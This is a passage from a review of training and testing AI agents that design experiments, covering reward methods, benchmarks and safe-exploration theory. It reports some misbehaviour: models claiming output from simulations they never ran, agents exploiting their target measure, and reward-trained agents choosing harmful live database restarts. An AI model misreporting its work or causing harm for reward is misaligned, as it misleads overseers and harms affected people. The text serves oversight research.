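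To predict the sentence, the network must represent which property matters. This may have broken the deadlock, since an agent cannot use a result it cannot interpret. In related tasks, agents trained without explanations had fixated on easy features such as colour and position. Training with explanations requires somebody to know the answer to every training task, which is easy in a simulator but not in open research.

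### Deep Adaptive Design

The second approach uses information as the reward. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) train a network that takes in all the experiments and results so far and outputs the next experiment. They were thinking of cases like an opinion survey that adapts to each respondent, where people will not wait minutes for a computer to work out the next question. Once trained, the network chooses in milliseconds.

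The natural reward for such a network is the total information gained over the whole series of experiments. To avoid the costly average over every possible explanation, Deep Adaptive Design takes a sample:

1. Draw an explanation θ₀ from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Let the network choose a series of experiments and simulate their results under θ₀. Call the whole record h.
3. Draw L other explanations, θ₁ to θ_L, from the prior.
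4. Calculate how probable the same results would have been under each explanation, and score the series:

score = log₂ [ p(h | θ₀) / average of p(h | θ₀), p(h | θ₁), …, p(h | θ_L) ]

The score is high if the results fit the true explanation much better than they fit the others. Suppose the database is at fault, the neural network chooses a restart, and the service speeds up. If the only other explanation in the sample is a network fault, the score is log₂ (0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. Training adjusts the neural network to raise the average score over many simulated series, without having to calculate a posterior.

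Foster and colleagues prove that the average score never exceeds the true information gain and approaches it as L grows. This is called the contrastive bound because it contrasts the true explanation with alternatives. The score cannot exceed log₂ (L + 1), because the true explanation still counts in the average even if the others could not have produced the results. With 1,023 alternatives, the limit is 10 bits. Two policies that actually gain 12 and 15 bits would both score at most 10, so training could hardly distinguish the better one.

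Because the score covers the whole series, the network can learn to plan ahead. In an example from Foster and colleagues, the task is to cut a line into three equal pieces. A greedy planner makes the first cut in the middle, whereas one that considers both cuts together makes it a third of the way along.

The method needs a formula for the probability of each result, but experimenters often have only a simulator. Some later versions work without the formula, and others keep adjusting the network during the experiment. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites several of them.

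### Language models that learn from a failed attempt

A language-model agent already has a kind of inner loop, because each result is added to the text it reads next. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to improve this loop if it scores each attempt separately. For example, an attempt at Minesweeper that hits a mine gets no reward, even if it reveals where several other mines are.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a training method that rewards an attempt partly for how well later attempts go. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Actions in the first attempt get credit for that attempt's score, plus 0.6 of the second attempt's score and 0.36 of the third's. A failure that leads to a success therefore earns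 some reward, although less than succeeding straight away.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on Minesweeper, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and a simulated online shop. The table compares LaMer with the best of four ordinary training methods.

| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
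|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In two of the three tasks, LaMer did worse at first and much better by the end, as expected of an agent that uses its first attempt to learn. It also did better on types of household task absent from training, succeeding at 81.0 percent of one type, compared with 58.1 percent after ordinary training.

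These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing more revealing actions and how much from making better use of what they reveal. Better use probably matters a good deal, since success at Minesweeper rose further, to 80.5 percent, when the researchers removed the record of earlier attempts and kept only the model's reflections.

The share of credit passed back to earlier attempts determines how much early failure the training tolerates. Jiang and colleagues got their best Minesweeper results with a share of 0.9 instead of 0.6, while intermediate values worked better on the other two tasks.

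*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the total reward depend only on the last attempt. The reward for each attempt is its score minus the previous attempt's score. If a win scores 10 and a loss −10, an agent that loses twice and then wins earns −10, 0 and 20, for a total of 10. An agent that wins all three times earns 10, 0 and 0, for the same total. Early failures therefore don't lower the total as long as the agent wins in the end, although discounting makes this inexact in practice.

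With this reward, the same 4-billion-parameter model reached 100 percent in the online shop by its fifth attempt. In Sokoban it rose from 40.6 percent on the first attempt to 77.3 percent on the last, compared with 71.9 percent for ordinary training and 68.8 percent for LaMer. Yang and colleagues measured LaMer at 70.3 percent in the online shop, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported 89.1 percent. The two set-ups clearly differ, so comparisons across the papers mean little.

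MAGE also trains agents to experiment on opponents. In noughts and crosses, the agent played a series of games against one of several programs without being told which, and had to work out the program's habits to beat it. Against one such program, agents trained with MAGE won 67.2 percent of their final games, while agents trained in the ordinary way won 41.4 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that their method could be adapted to human-computer interaction, where the same reward would encourage an agent to look for people's weaknesses.

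### Paying for exploration

Training on task success can make an agent explore less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore three simulated environments without a task. They counted how many items the agents discovered from a list of places, objects and possible uses of things. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 percent of the items on average, but only 18.8 percent after training on task success alone.

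The researchers then used this count as a separate reward. For every five training runs that rewarded task success, one rewarded exploration. The resulting agent completed 77.2 percent of its tasks, compared with 73.9 percent for the agent trained on tasks alone. When allowed to explore before receiving the task, it completed 79.5 percent, while the other agent did not improve.

In its failed runs, the agent trained on tasks alone repeated itself in 63.4 percent of its actions and never recovered from an error. After the mixed training, the repetition rate was 24.9 percent and the recovery rate was 20.1 percent.

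However, more exploration is not always better. When another agent received notes from only ten steps of exploration, it did worse than with no notes, whichever agent had done the exploring. A count of discoveries also gives equal credit to every item on the list, whether or not it could affect a decision, so an agent can raise its count by opening every cupboard in the house when the task only concerns the fridge.

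### Paying for informative questions

Rewarding expected information gain avoids some of this waste, because a question that cannot distinguish between the hypotheses gets no reward. Kriz and colleagues applied this reward to language models in October 2026, combining ideas from Deep Adaptive Design with the game of Twenty Questions. For each question the model in training proposed, a larger model, GPT-5, estimated the probability of each answer for each of 200 animals. The reward was the question's expected information gain over those animals, calculated from these estimates.

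Rewarding the expected gain matters because a good question can get an unhelpful answer by bad luck. A model rewarded for the expected gain identified 43.3 percent of the animals, while one rewarded for the gain from the actual answer identified 34.0 percent. The trained model also took about 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 seconds for the method of Choudhury and colleagues, which estimates the gain of each candidate question during play.

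The list of hypotheses used in training affects what the model learns. Kriz and colleagues trained one model on a list of 100 varied animals and another on a list of 100 mammals. In a general test, the first identified 41.3 percent of the animals and the second 16.7 percent. "Is it a mammal?" is one of the best opening questions for animals in general, but it gains no information when every animal on the list is a mammal, so training on that list does not reward it.

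Rewarding a model only for the next answer also fails to teach it to run preparatory tests. The researchers built a diagnostic game with 32 diseases and 24 tests, of which only eight worked in each case. A 25th test showed which eight worked but revealed nothing about the disease. A model rewarded for one step at a time ignored this preparatory test and could identify the disease in 30.2 percent of cases after five tests. A model whose reward also counted the following step learned to run the preparatory test first and reached 75.0 percent. Each model was trained only once, but the gap is large and theory predicts it.

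The most practical result is in clinical dialogue. Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a medical version of Twenty Questions, using lists of diseases from three specialties. The trained model then asked a simulated patient five questions, and GPT-5 chose a diagnosis from the conversation. Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 percent in dermatology cases whose diagnoses were not on the training lists, and from 84.8 to 90.2 percent in cases from specialties outside the training. These gains amount to four more correct diagnoses out of 95 and five more out of 92, which is encouraging but could partly be chance.

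Earlier in 2026, Hartmann and colleagues trained models on ordinary Twenty Questions and tested them on the same clinical benchmark using a different procedure. Accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent for their smaller model and barely changed for the larger one. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but practice with medical hypotheses probably accounts for part of the later study's better result.

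### Harm counts only if somebody charges for it

These methods differ in what they reward, but they have an omission in common.

| Method | What earns reward | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and colleagues | The value of the variable picked in the quiz | Acting in the wrong phase |
| Deep Adaptive Design | Information | Nothing |
| LaMer | Success | Needing more attempts |
| MAGE | Improvement between attempts | Invalid moves and long answers |
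| Ye and colleagues, exploration runs | Items discovered | Straying from the original model |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Information and a correct guess | Each question |
| Kriz and colleagues | Information | Nothing |

None of the deductions depends on how a test affects the thing or person tested. This is reasonable for a guessing game, where questions are harmless. But the simulated environments also hide the harm that experiments can do outside them. LaMer returns the agent to the same starting point after every failed attempt, so a wrong purchase in the online shop is undone.

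Suppose an agent in the slow-service tasks can restart either the live database or a copy, and that restarting the live database leads to the right repair 90 percent of the time and restarting the copy 85 percent. An agent that earns 1 point for a correct repair will learn to restart the live database, which cuts off every customer for ten minutes, because this raises its expected reward by 0.05 points. An agent that earns its reward in bits will learn the same, because the live restart gains 0.531 bits and the copy 0.390.

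A language model may already have some caution from earlier training. In their exploration training, Ye and colleagues penalize the model for moving away from the original, which might help preserve that caution, while Hartmann and colleagues set the equivalent penalty to zero. Neither reward includes any other incentive to be careful.

Trainers can give the agent a reason to avoid harm by penalizing it, as with the penalty for downtime. In this example, the agent will learn to use the copy only if the penalty for each live restart is more than 0.05 points. Trainers can also penalize only the harm that the simulator represents, and a simulated web service may not include any customers.

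Penalties work least well for rare disasters. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained this way are risk-neutral, because they consider only the average return, and that they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. Suppose a live restart has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the data, and trainers set the penalty for that at 40 points. The average penalty is 0.04 points, so the agent still prefers the live restart. The paper also proposes training changes that made agents sensitive to risk and to unknown odds in simple decision experiments. But to ensure that the agent never does a live restart, a trainer has to remove that action from its options.

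## Testing whether an agent experiments well

An agent that means no harm can still do harm by experimenting badly. In the clinic example, treatment A would cure 40 percent of patients and B 30 percent. If the agent tries each on only ten people, B will cure more people than A about 24 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent in the trial with 200 patients. The small trial results in one missed recovery on average instead of ten, but it is much more likely to lead the clinic to give everybody the worse treatment.

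Incompetence is a problem for oversight in its own right. A bad experiment uses up materials and exposes its subjects to risk for little in return, and it can leave people confident of something false. The correction to the A-Lab's 2023 paper illustrates the risk of false confidence.

An overseer can watch an agent work in a simulated world, where the right answer is already known, before trusting it with real experiments. Several research groups published such tests in 2026.

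### Buying evidence on a budget

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed diagnosis. Each of its simulated worlds has one outcome and a set of variables that might affect it. The agent has to name the outcome's direct causes and estimate how strong each one is. The variables have random strings for names, so a model can't rely on what it remembers about real subjects.

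The agent has a fixed budget that it can use before it submits its answer. Each case it observes uses a small amount of the budget, and each case in an experiment uses more. To run an experiment, the agent picks one or more variables and two settings for them, and the simulator randomly assigns half of the cases to each setting.

The hard part is telling direct causes from indirect ones. In the slow web service, suppose that a larger cache reduces the number of database queries, and that fewer queries make the service faster. An agent that enlarges the cache will see the service speed up even if the cache has no direct effect. To discover this, it has to enlarge the cache while keeping the number of queries constant, which makes it a controlled experiment in the benchmark's sense. (An engineer who only wants a faster service can ignore the distinction, but an agent that has to name direct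 causes can't.)

The agent also has to decide how many cases to buy. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size δ, each group needs about

n = 16σ² / δ²

cases, where σ² is the variance of the outcome within a group. An effect half as large needs four times as many cases. Keeping the other variables constant removes some of the variance, so a controlled experiment also needs fewer cases than an uncontrolled one.

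Liu and colleagues gave the agents five times the budget needed for a sensible strategy, which was to observe ten cases per variable and then run one properly sized controlled experiment on each plausible cause. With the same budget, an ordinary statistical procedure found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials, so the budget was more than enough for the task.

Liu and colleagues tested 13 models over 3,802 episodes. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 (with and without extended reasoning), Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1; GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra; Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro Preview; DeepSeek V4 Pro; and Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max. The researchers traced each wrong answer to the evidence the agent had at the time, and attributed 94.5 percent of the errors to experimental design. Typically the agent had never tested a candidate, had tested it without controls, or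 had obtained too few cases.

That percentage partly reflects the counting method. An agent that never tests a candidate has no test result to misread, so its reasoning weaknesses stay hidden. An agent that settles a candidate by carefully analyzing observed cases also counts as never having tested it.

A second study separates the two skills more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, received a ready-made set of results for each of 15 worlds. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 worlds when the results came from controlled experiments, and in 9 when they came from uncontrolled ones. The model could have obtained more data in either case. This suggests that it could interpret good evidence but often failed to notice when the evidence didn't address the question it was asked. Fifteen worlds is a small sample, so the gap could partly be chance.

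### More money or better design

With 125 times the budget, one agent's success rate rose from 17 to 78 percent, though not because the agent became more careful. It ran controlled experiments in only 15 percent of episodes at the largest budget and in none at smaller budgets. The share of its errors that came from untested candidates fell from 90 percent to zero, while the share from uncontrolled tests rose from 6 to 81 percent.

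The agent could succeed this way because many of the worlds do not require controls. Uncontrolled tests accounted for 44 percent of the errors in worlds where some variable acts on the outcome through another, but 1 percent in worlds without such chains. An overseer who saw only the overall success rate would probably conclude that the agent had learned to experiment.

Restricting the agent worked better than enriching it. When Liu and colleagues limited how many cases it could buy at once, its success rate rose from 21 to 64 percent, and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment from 22 to 73 percent. The best limit was seven cases, close to the 6.58 that a properly sized test required, so the limit in effect set the agent's sample size.

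A written five-step procedure had a similar effect. With it, three models that had never run a controlled experiment unprompted ran 2.7 to 4.5 per episode and scored 87, 73 and 40 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which didn't need the procedure, scored 100 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the capability. Their figures seem to support a weaker conclusion, since two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted scored only 60 and 53 percent, less than two of the three models given the procedure.

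Better design can also reduce the number of experiments needed. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that picks experiments to separate rival hypotheses. Across three benchmarks, the strongest competing methods needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match it. If each experiment uses a patient's time or a batch of material, running fewer of them matters more than the cost of computing.

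### A year of experiments in a greenhouse

In most benchmarks, an experiment returns its result at once. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, October 2026) simulates a greenhouse where a crop takes 180 days and the agent can't undo a planting. The agent runs four compartments for a year. For each crop, it chooses six settings, including day and night temperatures and the hours of artificial light. It can't change these settings later, only let the crop grow or destroy it.

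With two days of cleaning after each crop, a compartment can finish at most two crops in the year, so the agent sees no more than eight complete results. It then recommends one set of settings. Its score is the margin (revenue minus costs) those settings earn per square metre in three years of weather that the agent has not seen.

Ding and Feng tested three low-cost models on 48 sites with different hidden crops, facilities and prices. They compared the models with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the most promising settings to try next.

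| Method | Margin before experimenting | Margin after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | €29.34 | €33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | €28.35 | €29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | €26.86 | €28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | €25.36 | €28.02 |

A standard grower's setting earns €29.34 without any experiments (first row). After a year of experimenting, two of the three models ended below that figure, and the third barely passed it.

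Ding and Feng gave each model's results to the rival method and had it make the final recommendation, to test whether the models had gathered poor evidence or misread good evidence. On average this improved the margin by at most €1.67, much less than the gap of €3.99 to €5.60 between the models and the baseline. As in Causal Discovery Bench, the larger loss came before the final step.

The models also scheduled their plantings crudely. In at least 94 percent of the campaigns where they could read measurements from growing crops, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so those measurements could not affect what they planted next. This may have made little difference to their results, though, because the baseline did stagger its plantings and mid-season measurements did not improve its result either.

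The comparison favoured the baseline, which started from the standard grower's setting and used a statistical model that the researchers had fitted to other simulated sites. The language models had neither advantage. In a pilot, a plain version of Bayesian optimisation without this knowledge scored €7.30 below the standard setting. The gap between the baseline and the language models also shrank when the researchers changed the simulator to let more heat through the side walls, and for MiMo it disappeared.

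None of the three models was among the strongest available. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, GLM ran with its reasoning capped, and a whole campaign cost less than eight US cents. Stronger models might well do better, but someone choosing an agent for a real greenhouse may also be tempted by a cheap one. It would be easy to test whether agents do better when given the standard setting as a starting point.

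### Where other benchmarks agree

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests belief updating on its own. The study gave models the results of experiments on fictional proteins, along with all the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule, and compared their answers with the correct posterior. Without a reasoning step, five open-weight models ended with over 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein class than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the best of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal agent.

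A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal agent there too, but only when it could run code. When models could not run code, they identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported output from one they had never run. An overseer should therefore check for a record of the computation as well as the reported result.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested ten models on simulated chemical reactions. An agent had five experiments to identify which of 20 possible mechanisms it was seeing, and after each experiment a program reported how well every mechanism fitted the data. Nearly all the models read these reports correctly. They differed much more in how well they chose the next experiment and predicted its results under each mechanism. Other language models scored the choice of experiments, and these scores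 closely tracked final accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.92). However, one of the two chemists who checked the scores agreed with them only loosely.

Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, beat Bayesian optimisation in this test. This doesn't contradict the greenhouse result, because the Bayesian optimisation here included no knowledge of the chemistry and did worse than even five evenly spread experiments fixed in advance. A program that could simulate the mechanisms and estimate each experiment's information gain beat the best language model.

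Models do worse when they have a limited number of interventions and no list of possible explanations. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, September 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of them a leading model by then, on mapping every causal link among four to seven variables. The score combines the share of claimed links that are right with the share of real links found. Sonnet scored 31.7 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9, compared with 23.6 for random guessing and 42.7 for a classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions.

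About two-thirds of the classical algorithm's links were correct, compared with just over a third of the models' links. The models could have marked a link's direction as unknown, so their wrong links are a measure of false confidence. Sonnet scored slightly higher, at 36.1 percent, when it could only observe than when it could experiment. However, Deb and colleagues built their worlds to satisfy the classical algorithm's assumptions, which real systems often violate.

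*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to practical work. An agent has 15 experiments to repair a failing production system with about 25 controls, such as a bioreactor or a data centre. A repair counts if it achieves at least 90 percent of the improvement from the best known repair. For full acceptance, the agent must also explain the cause of the failure. Of the 12 models tested, GPT-6 Astra reached full acceptance in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4 percent.

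Because the simulator can grade every combination of settings an agent tries, Chen and colleagues could see where each investigation stopped. The two GPT-6 models tested a control that mattered, in the right direction, in almost 90 percent of cases, but they tried a repair that worked in only about half of their investigations. In the rest, their attempts usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Agents that tried a working repair recommended it 95 percent of the time. When the fault had two independent causes, no model repaired it in more than 6 percent of cases.

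In none of these four benchmarks did the best language model clearly beat a simpler procedure:

| Benchmark | What counts | Best language model | Simpler procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Exactly the right causes | GPT-6 Astra, 100% | 99.7% |
| Ding and Feng | Margin per square metre | GLM-5.3 Flash, €29.62 | €33.62 |
| Deb and colleagues | Correct causal links | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.7% | 42.7% |
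| Chen and colleagues | Working repairs | GPT-6 Astra, 53% | 51% |

The simpler procedures also have limits. The one in the last row, which ranks controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them, can't explain the fault well or repair a fault with two causes. All four also need someone to have already turned the problem into a list of variables. Language models are attractive as experimenters largely because they can start from a description in ordinary words.

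### A laboratory that rejected its own result

The best evidence that agents can experiment well comes from a study that used a real instrument. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, from October at the Institute of Science Tokyo. The instrument sends microwave pulses into a diamond containing tiny defects, then measures how brightly the defects glow under a laser. The agents' goal was to predict the glow after pulse sequences they had not measured.

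Several models divided the work. GPT-6, at its Pro setting, acted as principal investigator, GPT-5.6 proposed research questions, and GPT-6 Astra checked the mathematics. Claude Fable 5 ran the instrument, and Claude Opus 5 passed documents between the others. People had built the apparatus and set limits on its voltage and power.

The principal investigator proved that, for sequences of up to L pulses, L² + 1 different calibration measurements (ten for three pulses) are necessary and sufficient to predict all the rest. It then rejected the first plan for testing this law because ordinary interpolation between the planned measurements would have predicted the same results, so the experiment would have provided no information about which hypothesis was correct. The replacement plan used measurements for which the law predicted a clear signal and interpolation predicted none.

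Before collecting data, the agents set ten accuracy criteria and several controls. One control shifted the phase of every pulse by the same amount, which should not change the glow. The first full run met all ten criteria, but some controls failed, and the principal investigator classified the run as inconclusive.

The agent at the instrument traced the failure to drift. The signal had risen by 7.6 percent over the morning and jumped by another 2.9 percent at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. Two programs had alternated in ten-minute blocks, so they sampled the drifting signal at different times. The agents changed the procedure without relaxing the criteria, but a first short trial failed the controls again. After a second trial passed, they ran a new six-hour experiment in randomised order, which met every criterion and passed every control. The measured signal was 40.0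 units. The law had predicted 39.7, and interpolation had predicted zero.

This is exactly the judgement that agents lacked in the benchmarks, but it is one study, and Mansouri and colleagues built the system they were assessing. The protocol also stated in advance that a run with a failed control would be inconclusive, so the principal investigator had a rule to follow when the control failed, though the agents deserve some credit for writing that rule themselves. The agents also caused part of the problem. An earlier plan had used short, randomised cycles, which would probably have spread the drift more evenly, and they replaced these with the ten-minute blocks.

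The study differs from the benchmarks in its models, division of labour and rules, so nobody can tell which of these made the difference. But fixed criteria and a separate agent to judge the results are easy to copy. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) recommend both, as well as short tests before long runs. They warn that agents in physics commit to an explanation too early and exploit whatever measure they are supposed to improve. They have not yet measured how much their safeguards help.

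### Checking an agent before its first real experiment

An overseer can borrow several of these methods. One of the simplest is to give the agent false feedback and see whether it performs worse. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had agents search for genes with a particular effect, choosing 128 genes in each of five rounds. In some runs they shuffled the results, so that each gene came with another gene's measurement. On one dataset, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. The agent was choosing genes from memory, and the experiments contributed almost nothing. The models in that study are now old, but the test works on any agent.

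Grading only the final answer can hide the same weakness. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the two weakest models settled only 2 and 5 percent of the possible causes by experiment, yet they named exactly the right set in 13 and 33 percent of worlds. A well-written explanation is not a reliable sign either. When Kuroki and colleagues instructed nine models to reason through explicit steps, all nine wrote better predictions on average, but none became clearly more accurate. It is safer to check which experiments the agent ran, what it kept constant and whether it had enough cases.

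The practice task should resemble the real one, since skill may not carry over. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of ten models when it had a list of mechanisms and a report on how well each one fitted, but it almost never succeeded when it had to work out what to test in a failing system. The overseer should also test the whole set-up, including the agent's memory and tools. In the repair tests, an agent normally saw only its own notes and the latest result. When GPT-6 Astra had the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41 to 56 percent. The overseer should run several trials because scores can vary widely. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43, 22 and 31 percent in three runs on the same cases.

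Simulated worlds also leave out much of what goes wrong in real ones. Chen and colleagues warn against treating success in their benchmark as evidence that an agent is ready for real scientific work. Based on the diamond experiment, evaluators could also plant a fault in a practice run, such as a sensor that drifts over the morning, and see whether the agent finds it before reporting a result.

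## Ruling out experiments that cannot be undone

Practice runs can show how well an agent experiments, but they do not make real experiments reversible. In SlowLab's simulated greenhouse, a bad planting wasted half a year in one compartment, but a bad test in a real system can wipe the only copy of a database or kill a patient. It therefore makes sense for an overseer to decide which experiments the agent may never run before asking which ones are worth running. A result from reinforcement learning theory helps explain why an agent that aims to learn as much as possible should not make that decision itself.

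### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study an agent whose world never restarts and whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

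Let V(h) be the average future reward the agent can expect after a history h, with later rewards counting for less, and let V*(h) be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is asymptotically optimal (in the strong sense) if, in every computable world,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as time goes on, with probability 1.

A weaker version only requires the gap to vanish on average over time. Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would help.

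The theorem also assumes that in the agent's true world, no course of action brings rewards that stay close to the maximum forever (the No Heaven Assumption). Suppose the agent keeps passing a lever but, after pulling it 50 times, never pulls it again.

1. Imagine a second world that is exactly like the true one, except that the 51st pull brings maximum reward forever.
2. The agent never makes that pull, so it sees the same things in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
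3. In the second world, the agent could secure the maximum each time it passes the lever. It keeps settling for less, because the rewards it actually gets are those of the true world, which has no heaven.
4. The gap between V* and V therefore never closes in the second world, so the agent is not optimal in every computable world after all.

An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore pull the lever infinitely often. The same argument applies to any number of pulls and to any finite course of action a program could specify, so Cohen and colleagues call this step the "Try Everything" lemma.

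One of the things the agent tries may destroy it. If the probability of this is at least ε each time, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The agent can avoid destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to make the attempt. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no such opportunities left incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. With probability 1, then, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

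Choosing experiments by information gain does not prevent this. The result applies to BayesExp and Inq, two of the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, even though both explore according to how much they expect to learn.

The theorem does not show that every curious agent is doomed. It gives no timescale, and no language-model agent is guaranteed to be optimal in every computable world. An agent without that guarantee can also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives nothing until some unknown date, possibly never, and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.59, so the agent prefers it to the first. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the action will never give a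 reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up. It may miss a large reward, which is why it isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. It is not necessarily safe, because with a different prior it might judge a fatal action worth trying and take it before it stops exploring.

### Small risks add up

An agent does not have to try everything to get into trouble. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, express an agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm, as a product:

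P(no catastrophe in T steps) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T

s_t is the chance that step t causes no irreversible loss, given that no earlier step has caused one. If each experiment carries a 0.1 percent risk of such a loss, the chance of completing 1,000 experiments without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. For 5,000, it is under 1 percent. Karpathy's coding agent ran 700 experiments in two days. At this level of risk, it would have had about an even chance of finishing without an irreversible loss.

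To have a 99 percent chance of running 1,000 experiments without an irreversible loss, an agent must keep the risk of each one to about 1 in 100,000. Nobody could confirm a risk that low just by watching the agent, because 95 percent confidence would require about 300,000 experiments without a loss. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the real world people can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how probable it was.

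### A limit on average cost

One remedy is to give the agent a limit as well as a goal. In a constrained decision process, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets out formally, each action has a reward and a separate cost. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. A designer can add further costs, each with its own limit. Unlike the penalties discussed earlier, this method doesn't require anyone to decide how many points a lost database is worth. They only have to decide how much loss to allow.

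Its weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit d is one hour of lost work per task. An agent that wastes an hour on every task meets the limit, and so does an agent that loses nothing in 999 tasks but destroys 1,000 hours of work in the next. *SteinGate* (2026) makes this objection and replaces the average cost with a measure that can give more weight to extreme outcomes.

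Designers can also set the cost to 1 for any irreversible loss and 0 otherwise, so that the limit caps the probability of such a loss. But the agent still has to estimate that probability, and *BCPPO* (2026) notes that rare events provide little data for this. A loss that happens once in 1,000 tasks has a 61 percent chance of never appearing in 500 practice tasks.

Some methods guarantee that the agent stays within an unknown limit even while it learns. The two that Plaut and colleagues consider most relevant assume that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, can observe the costs, and is periodically reset, which is impossible after an irreversible loss.

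### Staying close to what has worked

Safe Bayesian optimisation restricts individual experiments instead of the average. It adds a safety rule to the method that beat the language models in the greenhouse. For each untried setting x, the method's statistical model gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The agent may try x only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

where h is the lowest acceptable result and β sets how cautious to be. The left-hand side is the lower confidence bound.

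Suppose an agent lowers a greenhouse's night temperature to save on heating, and a harvest below 25 kilograms per square metre would ruin the grower. At 18 degrees the harvest was 30. The model predicts 30 at 17 degrees, with an uncertainty of 1, and 29 at 14 degrees, with an uncertainty of 3. With β = 2 the lower bounds are 28 and 23, so the agent may try 17 degrees but not 14. Each result reduces the uncertainty at nearby temperatures, so the permitted range can gradually widen. Somebody has to supply at least one safe setting to start from.

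If β is chosen correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the lower bounds hold for all settings at every step. The user picks δ in advance. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the risk of each experiment, because the risk does not build up from one experiment to the next. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves a theorem of this kind for tuning robots.

In practice, engineers have given up the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the correct β with a rule of thumb, usually 2. In their simulations, the true function sometimes fell far outside the resulting bounds, even under fairly favourable conditions. Calculating a valid β requires an upper limit on the function's norm, roughly a measure of how irregular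 the function can be, and nobody knows how to derive that limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), guessing too low can lead to unsafe experiments, while guessing too high can leave the agent with nothing new it is allowed to try.

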